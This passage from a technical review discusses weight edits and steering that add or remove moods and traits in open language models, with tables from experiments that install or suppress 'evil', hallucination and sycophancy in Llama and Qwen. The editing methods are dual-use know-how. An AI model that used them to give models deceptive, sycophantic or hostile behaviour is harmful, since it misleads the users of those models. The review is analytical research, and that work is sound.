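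As the previous section explained, that formula would have worked only if Llama 3's default activations were already on the gloomy, positive side of zero. This is possible even though Llama 3 is cheerful, because zero on this scale does not mean an even temper. A cheerful model's reading can be positive and still be lower than it would be under a gloomy prompt.

failspy's own explanation is that the edit puts a "prompt" directly into the weights. Strengthening the direction makes the model act as if the prompt were there, and weakening it turns the prompt into a negative one that steers the model away. As an intuition this has held up fairly well, though the later theorem of Mazzawi and colleagues gives it only indirect support in MopeyMule's case, because the theorem covers adding a constant and not multiplying existing activity.

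failspy also presents the model as an example of removing a positivity that came from alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and harmless. That claim goes further than the procedure. failspy looked for a grumpy direction and strengthened it, and never looked for whatever produces the cheerfulness. The cheerful manner could still be there, with the gloom drowning it out.

failspy concedes that MopeyMule performs badly, jokes that an unhelpful model is bound to be unhelpful, and advises against using it for anything but demonstration. The joke points to a real difficulty, because for this particular trait success and damage look alike. A model that answers "I don't know" about the origin of the moon may be making no effort, as intended, or the edit may have interfered with its ability to recall the answer. One way to find out would be to give the same exam to MopeyMule and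 to the original model under the grumpy prompt. If MopeyMule did clearly worse, the edit would have damaged something that the prompt leaves alone.

### Perky Pat and the gloom-cheer axis

In July 2024 another developer, grimjim, reversed MopeyMule's weight changes using task arithmetic, a method that adds, subtracts or rescales the difference between two models' weights. If the original weights are W and MopeyMule's are W + Δ, then grimjim's model, Llama-3-Perky-Pat-Instruct-8B, has the weights W − Δ. The calculation required only the two published sets of weights, without prompts or new activations.

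On Hugging Face, grimjim reports that Perky Pat's replies seem more enthusiastic and longer than the original model's, and that Perky Pat clearly has "some unhealed damage". grimjim doesn't describe the damage or give sample replies.

MopeyMule is reported to be gloomy and terse, while Perky Pat is cheerful and wordy. These differences are consistent with gloom and cheer being opposite ends of a single axis, but they also suggest that Δ controls length as well as mood.

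The formula gives a stronger reason for caution. If failspy did use W + α r rᵀW, then Δ is α r rᵀW, and Perky Pat's weights are W − α r rᵀW, which is the ordinary removal edit. Perky Pat would then be Llama 3 with its gloom component reduced and no cheerfulness added.

In the gloom example from the earlier sections, ignoring feedback between layers, an edit strength of 1 would double the default reading of 2.8 to 5.6 in MopeyMule and reduce it to 0 in Perky Pat. Perky Pat would then have no component along the gloom direction, since a component pointing away from gloom requires a strength above 1. So Perky Pat may show only that Llama 3, which is already upbeat, becomes livelier with less gloom in its activations. This is a weaker finding than gloom and cheerfulness being opposite ends of a single axis.

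Another possible explanation is that many changes of this size would make Llama 3 gushing and long-winded, whatever their direction. Editing the model along a random direction with the same strength would test that. Judges who don't know which model wrote which reply would also help, since grimjim expected the opposite of MopeyMule and assessed the result alone.

To test directly whether gloom and cheer lie on one axis through the model's neutral state, researchers could derive a second direction from cheerful prompts and measure its angle to the gloomy one. An angle close to 180 degrees would support a single axis. An angle near 90 degrees would mean that gloom and cheer are largely separate features, and that a model could in principle show a good deal of both. A single merged model is not enough for this test because it does not provide the second direction.

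grimjim had a practical use in mind as well. The difference between the two files, which grimjim calls an Orthogonalized Vector Adaptation, could in principle be added to other models that people have fine-tuned from the same version of Llama 3. The mathematics makes this plausible for lightly tuned models. If fine-tuning has changed a matrix from W to W + E, then the correct edit would be α r rᵀ(W + E), and the borrowed one falls short by α r rᵀE. The error is small when E is small, provided that fine-tuning hasn't moved the trait direction itself.

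### A rap style, and a prompt that did not fit

On July 1, 2024, a few days before Perky Pat appeared, another Hugging Face user, anakin87, announced *yo-Llama-3-8B-Instruct*, a model that answers in rap. anakin87 followed failspy's recipe, using 1,024 Alpaca examples and telling the model in a system prompt to act like a rapper. This produced one candidate direction per layer. anakin87 applied the candidates one at a time, read the results on some examples and kept the direction that worked best. The finished model introduces itself in rhyming couplets, calling itself "a robot, a machine so fine."

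anakin87's failed attempt to install a more complex behaviour is more informative. The system prompt described an assistant that always gives the right answer but nonchalantly tries to talk the user into visiting Italy. The model did this systematically when prompted, but without the prompt, some of the directions made it mention Italy only now and then, and none did so reliably. One direction made the model digress, which anakin87 suggests may be one component of the full behaviour.

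That explanation is good, because every line of a reply can be written as rap, so rapping shifts the activations in a similar way whatever the question. To recommend Italy, the model has to answer the question, find a place to bring up Italy, and connect, say, a recipe or a tax problem to a holiday in Tuscany. Averaging over a thousand questions keeps only what those steps have in common, which may be little more than going off topic.

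This limits failspy's idea of a prompt in the weights. An edit along one direction can capture the part of a prompt that applies in much the same way to every conversation, which for a mood may be most of the prompt. It is poorly suited to a goal that requires different words in each conversation. Xu and Sheng found a similar limit with their orchid botanist, which lacked expert knowledge.

### A catalogue of 179 traits

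In December 2024, Allbert and colleagues extended the approach from a single mood to 179 personality traits. They drew the trait words from everyday adjectives and two standard models in personality psychology, the Five Factor Model and HEXACO, and wrote a system prompt for each. The one for "introverted" asked for reserved, thoughtful speech, frequent mentions of enjoying time alone, and discomfort with too much company. They ran 1,500 Alpaca prompts with and without these instructions and recorded the activations at layer 18, which they had found by trial to affect personality most.

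They used an uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B to study traits that commercial models suppress. Their replacement formula, as printed, acts on activations, so their samples may show runtime steering rather than a change that persists in a model file.

The samples all respond to a question about how a company should enter a new market. The unmodified model starts to lay out a strategy. The shy version's response includes stammering and nervous laughter, proposes starting small, and then repeats "you know" eight times before the printed sample breaks off. Its shyness is unmistakable, but it contains almost no advice. The paranoid version's response recommends "a healthy dose of skepticism", warns that its advice comes with no guarantee of success, and includes a claim that it isn't one to shy away from a challenge. It expresses no suspicion of anyone, and a reader who did not know the label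 might well call it cautious.

The shy version writes out its nervous laughter, and MopeyMule writes out its sighs, yawns and shrugs. Such descriptions are common in scripts and online role-play, and the directions used to modify both models came from prompts that told the model to adopt a manner. Such a direction may therefore capture the performance of a trait, including its clichés, as much as the trait itself.

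Allbert and colleagues give a single range of usable strengths, 1.3 to 1.4, for the whole method and don't say how many of the 179 traits they tried it on. Their table of samples shows four altered personalities, and screenshots of a chat program they built show a few others, such as "charismatic" and "humble". They also built another version of the program that let users create their own personality by adjusting its main dimensions, but kept it private because of safety concerns.

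To see how the model organizes the traits, they then used the k-means algorithm to sort the 179 trait vectors into 20 groups of vectors that lie close together. Many of the groups make intuitive sense. "Shy" is grouped with "timid", "anxious", "humble" and "submissive", and "logical" with "analytical" and "scientific". Other groups are stranger, such as the one that puts "homebody" with "adventurous" and "outgoing". "Honest" and "dishonest" are in separate groups, but "dishonest" is grouped with "confident", "independent" and "resilient".

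The groups also suggest that gloom, one end of the gloom-cheer axis, is not a single direction in the model. If it were, the words for it should have ended up closer together, but "depressive" is grouped with "nihilistic" and "solipsistic", "pessimistic" with "critical", "paranoid" and "skeptical", and "apathetic" with "aloof" and "indifferent". MopeyMule's manner has something of all three.

The grouping is weak evidence, however. K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, so getting 20 groups is not a finding about the model. The vectors also come from system prompts, so two vectors may be similar only because their prompts use similar words. The position of "Homebody", for example, may be due to the wording of its prompt.

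Another result depends heavily on the method of analysis. Allbert and colleagues compressed the trait vectors to a few dimensions in three different ways, then looked for the traits nearest to a group of harmful ones, such as "sadistic" and "violent". With one method, the five nearest were "competitive", "confident", "determined", "bold" and "tenacious". None of these is in the top five for the other two methods, which both include "vindictive", "machiavellian" and "manipulative". Allbert and colleagues nevertheless describe the traits as consistently ranked closest, and suggest that they could be precursors of harmful behaviour. Their table gives little support for this, at least for "confident" and "determined".

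The paper also states that the method changes personality without affecting the model's overall understanding, but it does not test this. It contains no trait scores or capability tests, and it leaves the effect on performance and the stability of traits over long conversations to future work.

### The limits of hand-picked examples

MopeyMule and *yo-Llama-3-8B-Instruct* show that a model file can produce a distinctive manner without a prompt or conventional training. The failures show that an edit can also leave a model repeating itself, make its help worse along with its mood, or reproduce only part of the behaviour requested in the prompt used to derive the edit.

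These case reports don't show how often an edit succeeds. anakin87 had one candidate direction for each of 32 layers, chose the best by eye and published the result. That is a sensible way to make a rap model, but the best of 32 candidates can look good even if most of the directions do nothing useful. Nobody knows how many other moods people tried and abandoned.

All four projects also used Llama 3 8B or a variant of it, so they offer no evidence about other models. None of them compared its edit with one along an unrelated direction, so the effect of the chosen direction can't be separated from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

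Controlled tests followed in 2026. Xu and Sheng scored their edits on questions they had not used for tuning and compared the edits with system prompts and further training. Perin and colleagues tested their edits on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 against several other methods.

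## Controlled experiments: adding and removing traits by weight edits

In March 2026 Xu and Sheng compared weight edits with a system prompt and with further training, using questions that were not used to build the edits. They tested eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. Only the first two are moods, so their averages are limited evidence about mood.

### Eight styles on Llama 3 8B

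For each style, Xu and Sheng had GPT-4 choose among candidate directions, one from each layer, then tuned the strength to balance style against quality. They applied the chosen direction with the amplifying formula, W + α r rᵀW. The final test used 320 prompts from the Vicuna benchmark, a collection of open-ended chat questions.

A version of GPT-4 rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 10, with GPT-4's own answer as the reference for a 10, and judged whether the answer showed the style. The table gives averages over the eight styles.

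| Version of Llama 3 8B | Quality | Answers showing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Preference training | 7.71 | 82% |
| Weight edit, strength 1.0 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Weight edit, tuned strength | 7.13 | 95% |
| Tuned edit, then preference training | 7.95 | 96% |

Preference training here means direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Xu and Sheng used 10,000 examples generated by GPT-4 for each style.

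The tuned edit came within four points of the system prompt without any style instructions in the conversation, which is a strong result for a method without training. Xu and Sheng write that the edit matches system prompts in quality and gives "substantially higher style adherence", but their own figures put the prompt ahead on both measures. The prompt also led on both for the poetic style, the only style reported separately, scoring 97% and 7.58 to the edit's 92% and 7.17.

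The claim of higher adherence does hold against preference training. Xu and Sheng suggest that training teaches a model to use a style selectively, falling back on neutral language when a subject is sensitive or unfamiliar. The higher quality ratings after training deserve some suspicion because GPT-4 wrote the training examples and reference answers and also judged the results, which gives an advantage to a model trained to write like GPT-4.

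### What the quality ratings measure

The result at strength 1.0 is odd. An edit that is too weak would explain the low adherence, but it should also disturb the model less than the tuned edit does. Its quality should therefore fall between the unedited model's 7.89 and the tuned edit's 7.13, but it was 5.23.

The rating instructions partly explain this result. GPT-4 gave a single score for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and adherence to the requested style, so a useful answer in the wrong style lost points. But the unedited model, which never showed any style, should then have scored lowest, and it had one of the highest ratings. GPT-4 presumably rated that model without being given a style to look for. If so, 7.89 and 7.13 are ratings on different criteria, and the difference between them doesn't measure how much the edit reduced answer quality.

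Comparing the edit with the system prompt is safer because both were meant to produce a style and did so about equally often. The edit scores half a point out of ten lower than the system prompt.

The unedited model's 0% is also hard to accept as a measurement. Llama 3 is cheerful by default and seldom brief, and the judge was told to answer no only if a style was clearly missing, so some ordinary answers should have passed as happy or verbose. Perin and colleagues, using a different judge, found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B scored 81 out of 100 for optimism before any edit. The 0% may have been assigned by convention because nobody had asked the model to adopt a style. If so, the happy edit's success rate includes answers that would have passed without it.

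### What is left for mood alone

Xu and Sheng do not give separate results for happy and sad, but their averages imply a minimum. Eight styles averaging 95% total 760 points, and subtracting 92 for the poetic style leaves 668 for the other seven. Even if concise, verbose, Chinese, French and rap all scored 100%, happy and sad would total 168 points. The two moods therefore averaged at least 84%, though one could have been as low as 68%.

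A similar calculation works for quality. In a separate language test with the same rubric, the French edit scored 7.25 and the Chinese edit 6.85. Removing these scores and the poetic edit's 7.17 from the overall average leaves an average of 7.15 for the other five styles. The moods therefore probably did not score much lower than the rest, unless the concise, verbose and rap edits scored unusually high.

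The averages still mix very different tasks. A judge can easily tell whether an answer is in French, and the "concise" prompt sets a 50-word limit, but sadness has no such clear test. Xu and Sheng print their prompts for optimism and pessimism but not for happy and sad. Their pessimism prompt describes despair mixed with irony, which is not the same as sadness.

The edited models' sample answers to a question about what they are are also uneven. The pessimistic model calls itself a cold, calculating machine and says it will wait for users until the heat death of the universe. The optimistic one plainly describes a language model and offers to help, which an unedited Llama might well have done. The rapper claims to be "the mic's best friend" five times in a few lines. A judge would rightly count that as rap, and the repetition would not lower the adherence score.

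The pessimistic and poetic directions seem to overlap. Both sample replies open with "A question that gets to the heart of", and both call the model a simulacrum. The prompt used to derive the poetic direction required Shakespearean English, but the poetic sample contains no "thee" or "thou". When Xu and Sheng put the pessimistic direction into a model that describes images, it described a stop sign guarding "the threshold to another world", which is more wistful than pessimistic. Perhaps both directions contain a general shift towards literary writing. Measuring the angle between them would show how much they share.

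When an edited model declined a harmful request, it gave a short standard refusal with no trace of its style. Xu and Sheng suspect that the activity behind refusal is large enough to mask the style. The mood therefore does not show in every response, even though the edit changes every layer.

Xu and Sheng also don't fully explain how GPT-4 chose the layers. The instructions they print for this step are to pick the layer at which the model refuses least, a criterion left over from work on refusal. They may have reworded the instructions for styles without printing the new version. If they did not, GPT-4 chose the layer for sadness by a criterion unrelated to sadness. A poor choice of layer would weaken the edits, so this flaw does not undermine the 95% figure, but nobody can repeat the selection from the paper.

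Xu and Sheng do not compare their edits with runtime steering along the same directions or with an edit along a random direction. The random edit would show how much of the effect depends on the direction. They also never subtract a mood, and they use the ordinary removal formula only on directions connected with harmful requests.

### Knowledge after the edit, and 14 other models

After the edit, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 69.24 to 68.75, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 70.12 to 69.44. Llama's scores on five other tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense fell by about one point or less. Both models lost more on a test of truthfulness, where their scores fell by over three points.

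Xu and Sheng print one row of scores for each edited model without naming the style, so readers can't tell which scores, if any, are for sadness. These tests can also miss damage. Software commonly scores a multiple-choice exam by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, without having the model write any text. An edit could make a model ramble and still leave it able to give the right letter the highest probability.

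Xu and Sheng tested the method on 14 other models with between 1.8 and 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and InternLM families. Quality typically fell by less than half a point, and the better models stayed ahead of the weaker ones. But Xu and Sheng report only quality for these models, and an edit with no effect would also have preserved quality. The results therefore show that the edit rarely ruins a model, but not how often it gives a model a style.

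### Adding evil, hallucination and sycophancy

Perin and colleagues published a more demanding comparison in September 2026. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three traits from the Persona Vectors benchmark: evil, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy. Their edit is related to orthogonalization and writes along the trait direction, but it builds its own input direction, so it can add a trait that a matrix did not already express.

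Perin and colleagues compared orthogonalization with three main alternatives: runtime steering, Sun and colleagues' Steer2Edit, and a task vector from a model fine-tuned on answers that showed the trait. Steer2Edit is closer to orthogonalization than runtime steering is, because each component keeps the input direction Wᵀr. The task vector, unlike orthogonalization, requires training. Each edited model answered the benchmark's 20 evaluation questions ten times, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the 200 answers for the trait and for coherence. For each method, Perin and colleagues report the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 70.

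Each cell below gives the trait score, then MMLU, then GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and trait added | Unedited | Runtime steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Fine-tuned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 14 / 67.3 / 75.8 | 27 / 63.5 / 74.9 | 63 / 68.3 / 76.4 | 96 / 65.2 / 60.0 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 62 / 67.4 / 73.1 | 89 / 64.0 / 76.3 | 99 / 68.1 / 73.4 | 95 / 65.8 / 76.4 |
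| Llama, sycophancy | 4 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 64 / 67.3 / 75.4 | 81 / 63.4 / 73.8 | 95 / 68.2 / 74.5 | 90 / 65.9 / 76.0 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 9 / 71.8 / 78.3 | 5 / 63.6 / 53.5 | 62 / 71.8 / 79.5 | 74 / 71.8 / 74.3 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 89 / 71.9 / 71.6 | 94 / 63.5 / 76.6 | 100 / 70.7 / 74.2 | 74 / 71.5 / 79.5 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 90 / 71.6 / 75.7 | 50 / 65.4 / 72.0 | 90 / 71.8 / 77.5 | 60 / 71.6 / 78.2 |

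Among the training-free methods, the task vector scored highest in five of the six rows and was less than a point behind steering in the sixth. MMLU scores hardly changed. Scores on GSM8K, which requires a model to write out its reasoning, fell by about four points in both hallucination rows, so that trait did weaken written reasoning somewhat. Fine-tuning gave Llama an evil score of 96, compared with 63 for the task vector, but lowered its GSM8K score by 17 points.

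The removal experiment, described below, allows a comparison with system prompts, because Perin and colleagues gave the unedited models prompts that demanded each trait. With these prompts, Llama scored 95 for evil, 98 for hallucination and 92 for sycophancy, and Qwen scored 70, 80 and 65. In both models, the edits produced higher scores than the prompts for hallucination and sycophancy but lower scores for evil. The prompted text was easier to read. Llama's coherence was 91 with the evil prompts and 71 with the evil edit. Xu and Sheng also found that an edit can make a model express a trait about as often as a prompt does, but that it harms the writing somewhat more.

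The coherence rule also allows some incoherent answers, because it applies only to the average. For the evil edit on Llama, coherence averaged 70.55 with a standard deviation of 17 across questions, so the answers to some questions must have scored well below 70. For hallucination, coherence stayed at 87 with Steer2Edit but fell to 74 with the training-free task vector. The training-free task vector preserved ability better as measured by MMLU, but someone reading the answers might have preferred Steer2Edit.

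### Did the settings fit the test?

Perin and colleagues do not describe a separate set of questions for choosing strengths, and they appear to report scores on the same questions they used to choose. This favours settings that scored well by chance. Sun and colleagues used held-out data to choose the settings for their own experiments.

The effect is probably small here. Perin and colleagues tried only five strengths for their own edit, with a band of layers chosen from earlier work, while the settings for Steer2Edit were chosen from 125 combinations. Luck in picking one of five strengths cannot turn a 14 into a 63. The limited range of the search is a more serious concern. For sycophancy on Llama, the selected strengths for both steering (1.2) and the edit (0.05) were the highest on their lists, so the scores of 64 and 95 may not be the best that either method can do.

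### When a trait is missing to begin with

Steer2Edit's results are relevant to orthogonalization because both methods can only rescale what a component already writes along the trait direction. One would therefore expect both to work well on traits that a model shows a little and badly on traits that it never shows. Steer2Edit raised hallucination from 17 to 89 on Llama and from 11 to 94 on Qwen, but it raised evil from zero to only 27 on Llama and 5 on Qwen.

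The pattern is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. A trait score of zero does not mean that the model's activations have no component along the direction. Runtime steering, which can add a direction whether or not the model uses it, also scored low on evil, at 14 and 9. Evil is evidently hard to install, perhaps because later training counteracted it. Still, the one edit that covered several layers and used its own input direction scored above 60 on both models.

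### Humour, optimism and two more models

In an appendix, Perin and colleagues add humour and optimism to the same two models. These are the closest of their traits to ordinary moods, whereas hallucination is hardly a temperament and few people want to install evil.

Humour rose from nearly zero to 79 on Llama and 88 on Qwen, while scores on both exams changed by less than half a point. This is the best evidence in either study that a weight edit can install a light manner in a model that otherwise lacks it. Optimism rose from 81 to 97 on Llama and from 83 to 99 on Qwen. These high starting scores left little room for an increase, so the result is more informative about how upbeat the models are by default than about the edit. Perin and colleagues don't compare either edit with steering or a prompt. They also give no coherence scores for these two traits, though every selected setting had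 to score at least 70.

The other two models were Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, and Ministral 3 14B, from Mistral. Adding the evil trait gave scores of 84 on Gemma and 69 on Ministral, and the scores for hallucination and sycophancy exceeded 90 on both. Gemma lost between 0.9 and 2 points on MMLU, and Ministral lost almost nothing. These tests measure the traits directly, so they are better evidence that the method generalizes than a quality rating on 14 models. However, three of the four models in the study are of a similar kind and size, and all four are much smaller than the largest models in use.

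The effect of an edit depends on where it is made. Xu and Sheng change every layer, whereas Perin and colleagues edited a window of four layers at different depths in Llama. Windows in the middle of the model produced the strongest traits, with a smaller rise near the end, and coherence fell most in the same places. Early windows lowered MMLU scores more. Editing the feed-forward outputs as well as the attention outputs brought no consistent gain. Some of the quality loss from Xu and Sheng's edits may therefore have come from changing layers and blocks that contributed little to the style.

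### Removing a trait that a prompt demands

To test removal, Perin and colleagues reversed the sign of each edit and gave the model a system prompt that demanded the trait. For each trait, they paired five such prompts with 20 questions and collected ten answers per pairing, for a total of 1,000 answers. They reused the edit strengths from the first experiment, which avoids the problem of choosing settings on the test itself. The table cells again give trait score, MMLU and GSM8K, but a low trait score now means success.

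| Model and trait removed | Prompted, unedited | Runtime steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Fine-tuned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 59 / 68.7 / 74.9 | 0.1 / 63.6 / 77.1 | 0.5 / 68.3 / 76.7 | 9 / 67.6 / 75.9 |
| Llama, hallucination | 98 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 79 / 67.2 / 77.3 | 5 / 64.4 / 75.4 | 2 / 68.5 / 78.5 | 26 / 67.4 / 75.6 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 54 / 68.1 / 76.3 | 5 / 62.2 / 72.8 | 15 / 68.4 / 77.0 | 32 / 67.0 / 76.7 |
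| Qwen, evil | 70 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 13 / 71.6 / 78.3 | 0 / 69.9 / 75.7 | 0.2 / 71.5 / 77.6 | 24 / 71.7 / 79.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 80 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 39 / 71.0 / 74.3 | 34 / 24.1 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 69.7 / 72.6 | 34 / 71.9 / 76.7 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 11 / 71.5 / 75.6 | 4 / 69.4 / 72.7 | 3 / 71.7 / 78.7 | 10 / 71.7 / 79.8 |

On Llama, a prompt telling the model to be evil raised its evil score to 95, and the edit lowered it to 0.5 with the prompt still in place. The text stayed readable, with a coherence score of 84. Removal worked far better than addition for this trait. Steer2Edit, which had struggled to add evil, removed it as completely as the training-free task vector did. The formula predicts this asymmetry because the prompt supplies the trait, so an edit that can only rescale existing activity can scale it down.

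Steer2Edit's result on Qwen shows again why trait scores should be read alongside coherence and capability scores. The edit appeared to cut hallucination from 80 to 34, but it had destroyed the model. Coherence was 0.09 out of 100, MMLU accuracy was at the level of guessing among four answers, and the model could solve almost no mathematics problems.

Steering may look worse in this table than it should. The steering strengths came from the first experiment, where higher values either lay outside the search or made the text incoherent or less trait-like. A stronger push away from evil might still have produced readable text. The edit strengths were chosen the same way, but the edits' scores were already close to zero and had little room to improve.

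Strict orthogonalization removes a trait direction by setting the component along it to zero. The training-free task vector with its sign reversed subtracts an amount that depends on the input and can push the component below zero. The result is more accurately described as a model that leans strongly away from evil than as a model without the direction. Neither study applied strict orthogonalization, at full strength and across all the matrices that write to the residual stream, to a mood or personality trait. Other training-free methods differ even more from orthogonalization. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026), for instance, describes isolating a persona by masking weights, which switches off parts of the model and involves no such trait direction.

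These edits suppressed traits that a prompt had induced. Traits that the model shows without a prompt may be harder to remove, and Perin and colleagues did not test the obvious candidate, unedited Llama's optimism score of 81. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three different weight edits failed to remove a broad tendency to misbehave that fine-tuning had produced. One of them subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions. That part was only 0.3% of the whole change, and subtracting it removed no more of the tendency than subtracting a random piece of the same size. Projecting the directions out while the model ran removed about a third of the tendency. The two studies used different models and edits, so their results do not conflict, but an edit that suppresses a prompted trait may not remove one acquired in training.

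Steady exam scores don't guarantee that an edit has removed only the intended trait. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines 1,000 weights selected for their role in sycophancy. Intervening on them also changed how models revised their answers in response to information in the conversation. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no flattery, about a third of the original 1,000 weights were selected again. An edit that stops a model from deferring to users might therefore also make it less responsive to reliable sources. MMLU and GSM8K would not detect this, because their questions don't include users' opinions or claims from sources.

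### Weight edit against runtime steering at one layer

The tables above don't compare editing and steering on equal terms, because the evil edit on Llama changed six layers while steering acted at one. Perin and colleagues ran a second comparison in which both methods acted only at layer 16, over a range of strengths. They tried steering at the output of the whole layer and at the output of the attention block, where the edit acts. Testing both was sensible because in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, trained shifts after the whole layer did better than shifts inside it.

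The edit gave a better trade-off between trait score and MMLU than steering at either place. The researchers conclude that the advantage seems to come from "encoding the intervention in the model weights" and not from the choice of layer, module or strength.

The measurement is useful, but the conclusion does not follow. Consider what each method does to the output of a matrix W with input z:

weight edit: Wz + α(k·z)r

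runtime steering: Wz + cr

The edit adds an amount of r that varies from token to token, α(k·z), while steering adds the same amount, c, every time. The two methods in the experiment therefore differ in whether the push depends on the input. Where the push is stored does not affect the text. Software could compute α(k·z) while the model runs and add that much of r to the output, producing the same activations as the edit without changing the weights. Conversely, a bias can store the constant cr, as the mathematical section explained, which makes steering part of the model's parameters.

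*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence in general form and compares the side effects of different control methods. For each question, it uses a pair of answers that differ only in the trait, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures the model's preference, and their sum measures how likely the model still is to give a sensible reply of either kind.

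Suppose a model gives the favourable review a probability of 0.02 and the unfavourable one 0.01. The ratio is 2 and the sum is 0.03. If a push changes the probabilities to 0.004 and 0.001, the ratio rises to 4 while the sum falls to 0.005. The model now leans more towards praise, but it is also more likely to write something that is not a proper review.

On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Xu and colleagues found similarly shaped curves for trained weight changes, adapters and steering vectors. Preference rose steadily at low strengths and then levelled off, while the sum was highest near a strength of zero and fell on both sides. Their explanation is that a model's later layers can only interpret activations that resemble those from training, and that any large enough change moves activations outside that range. This is evidence against the idea that weight edits escape the trade-off. It is still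 compatible with the result at layer 16, because curves of a similar shape can lie at different heights.

The dependence on input is a better explanation. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive the error from replacing a weight change with a constant vector. As with prompts, the best constant is the average shift, and its error grows as the shift varies more across inputs. For the edit above, the average squared error is α² times the variance of k·z.

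For three tokens with k·z of 10, 6 and 2, an edit of strength 0.05 adds 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 units of the trait. Steering with the best constant adds 0.3 to each, which is too little for the first token and three times too much for the last. If tokens with low k·z are common in exam questions, steering will disturb the model's answers more than the edit does for the same average push. This would explain the plots, because Perin and colleagues build k from the average input in answers to the trait questions, and an exam on law or chemistry looks quite different. Nobody has yet reported how large k·z is on MMLU questions.

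An experiment by Sun and colleagues gives this some support. When they used the average input as the input direction, performance on unrelated tasks got worse, although the edit was still in the weights. The side effects of a weight edit can therefore depend on which inputs trigger it. Sun and colleagues think their edits work better than steering because the edits concentrate on the attention heads and neurons that matter for the behaviour. That cannot explain the advantage at layer 16, where Perin and colleagues edited a whole attention matrix.

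Using MMLU to measure the edit's side effects probably also makes the edit look better than it is. In the main experiment, the edit hardly affected MMLU at any usable strength, and loss of coherence limited how strong the edit could be. Plotting trait score against coherence at layer 16 would be a harder test.

Two further runs would show whether storing a trait in the weights has any effect of its own. The first would steer with the variable amount α(k·z), which should match the edit token for token. The second would store the constant vector as a bias, which should match ordinary steering. If both matched, the reason to put a trait into the weights would be convenience, since the file needs no extra code and a user cannot leave the trait out.

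## Measurements of side effects: how one trait edit moves other traits

An edit that removes one trait can also weaken others. Perin and colleagues give the most direct evidence, because they tested each removal edit on all three of their main traits: evil, hallucination and sycophancy. Each score below comes from the model's answers under system prompts telling it to show the trait named in the column heading.

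| Model and edit | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no edit | 95 | 98 | 92 |
| Llama minus evil | 0.5 | 94 | 71 |
| Llama minus hallucination | 26 | 2 | 51 |
| Llama minus sycophancy | 63 | 89 | 15 |
| Qwen, no edit | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Qwen minus evil | 0.2 | 70 | 37 |
| Qwen minus hallucination | 0.02 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Qwen minus sycophancy | 43 | 58 | 3 |

All twelve scores for untargeted traits fell, but by very different amounts. On Llama, removing hallucination cut the evil score from 95 to 26 and the sycophancy score from 92 to 51, while removing evil left the hallucination score at 94. On Qwen, removing hallucination lowered the evil score to 0.02, slightly lower than removing evil did.

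The evil score of 26 on Llama is an average with a standard deviation of 29 across prompts, so some prompts still produced answers with high evil scores. Coherence also fell from 91 to 74, so part of the drop in evil may come from damaged text. Damage can't explain the result on Qwen, where coherence stayed at 88.

### Why the hallucination edit had the widest effect

One possible explanation is that the traits' directions partly overlap. All three traits involve saying things that an honest, well-meaning assistant would not say. Perin and colleagues don't report the angles between the directions, although they could calculate them from vectors they already have.

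The edits also differ in strength. On Llama, the hallucination edit has a strength of 0.03 in each of 17 layers, while the evil and sycophancy edits have strengths of 0.04 and 0.05 in each of only six layers. Changes from different layers add up in the residual stream, so multiplying the strength by the number of layers gives a rough total: 0.51 for hallucination, 0.30 for sycophancy and 0.24 for evil. On Qwen the totals are 0.50, 0.28 and 0.24. The average fall in the two untargeted traits follows the same order, at 55, 20 and 12 points on Llama and 64, 25 and 19 on Qwen. Strength probably explains a good part of this pattern but not all of it, because the hallucination edit is about twice as strong as the evil edit but lowered the other traits three to five times as much.

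Some traits also seem easier to reduce than others. Evil fell by at least 27 points whenever another trait was the target, whereas hallucination on Llama never fell by more than 9. A model slightly less inclined to invent facts may still invent an answer, and the judge will still give that answer a high hallucination score.

Alternatively, the hallucination edit may simply make the model follow all persona prompts less. Without a prompt, unedited Qwen scores 0 for evil and 4 for sycophancy. With the hallucination edit and a prompt demanding those traits, it scores nearly the same, 0.02 and 7. Playing a character involves making things up, so an edit against invention could plausibly have this effect. The evil edit on Llama doesn't work this way, because the edited model still followed the hallucination prompts almost fully.

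Testing an unrelated, harmless persona would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could tell the model with hallucination removed to talk like a pirate and have a judge score the result. If the model failed to adopt this persona too, the edit would have weakened obedience in general, but if it still talked like a pirate, evil and hallucination would have something more specific in common. Repeating the test with edits of equal total strength, including one along a random direction, would show how much edit strength alone affects the scores. Perin and colleagues report none of these controls. They also don't report evil or sycophancy scores after adding hallucination, a test that would need no persona prompt and so could not depend on obedience.

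### Truthfulness, insults and refusals

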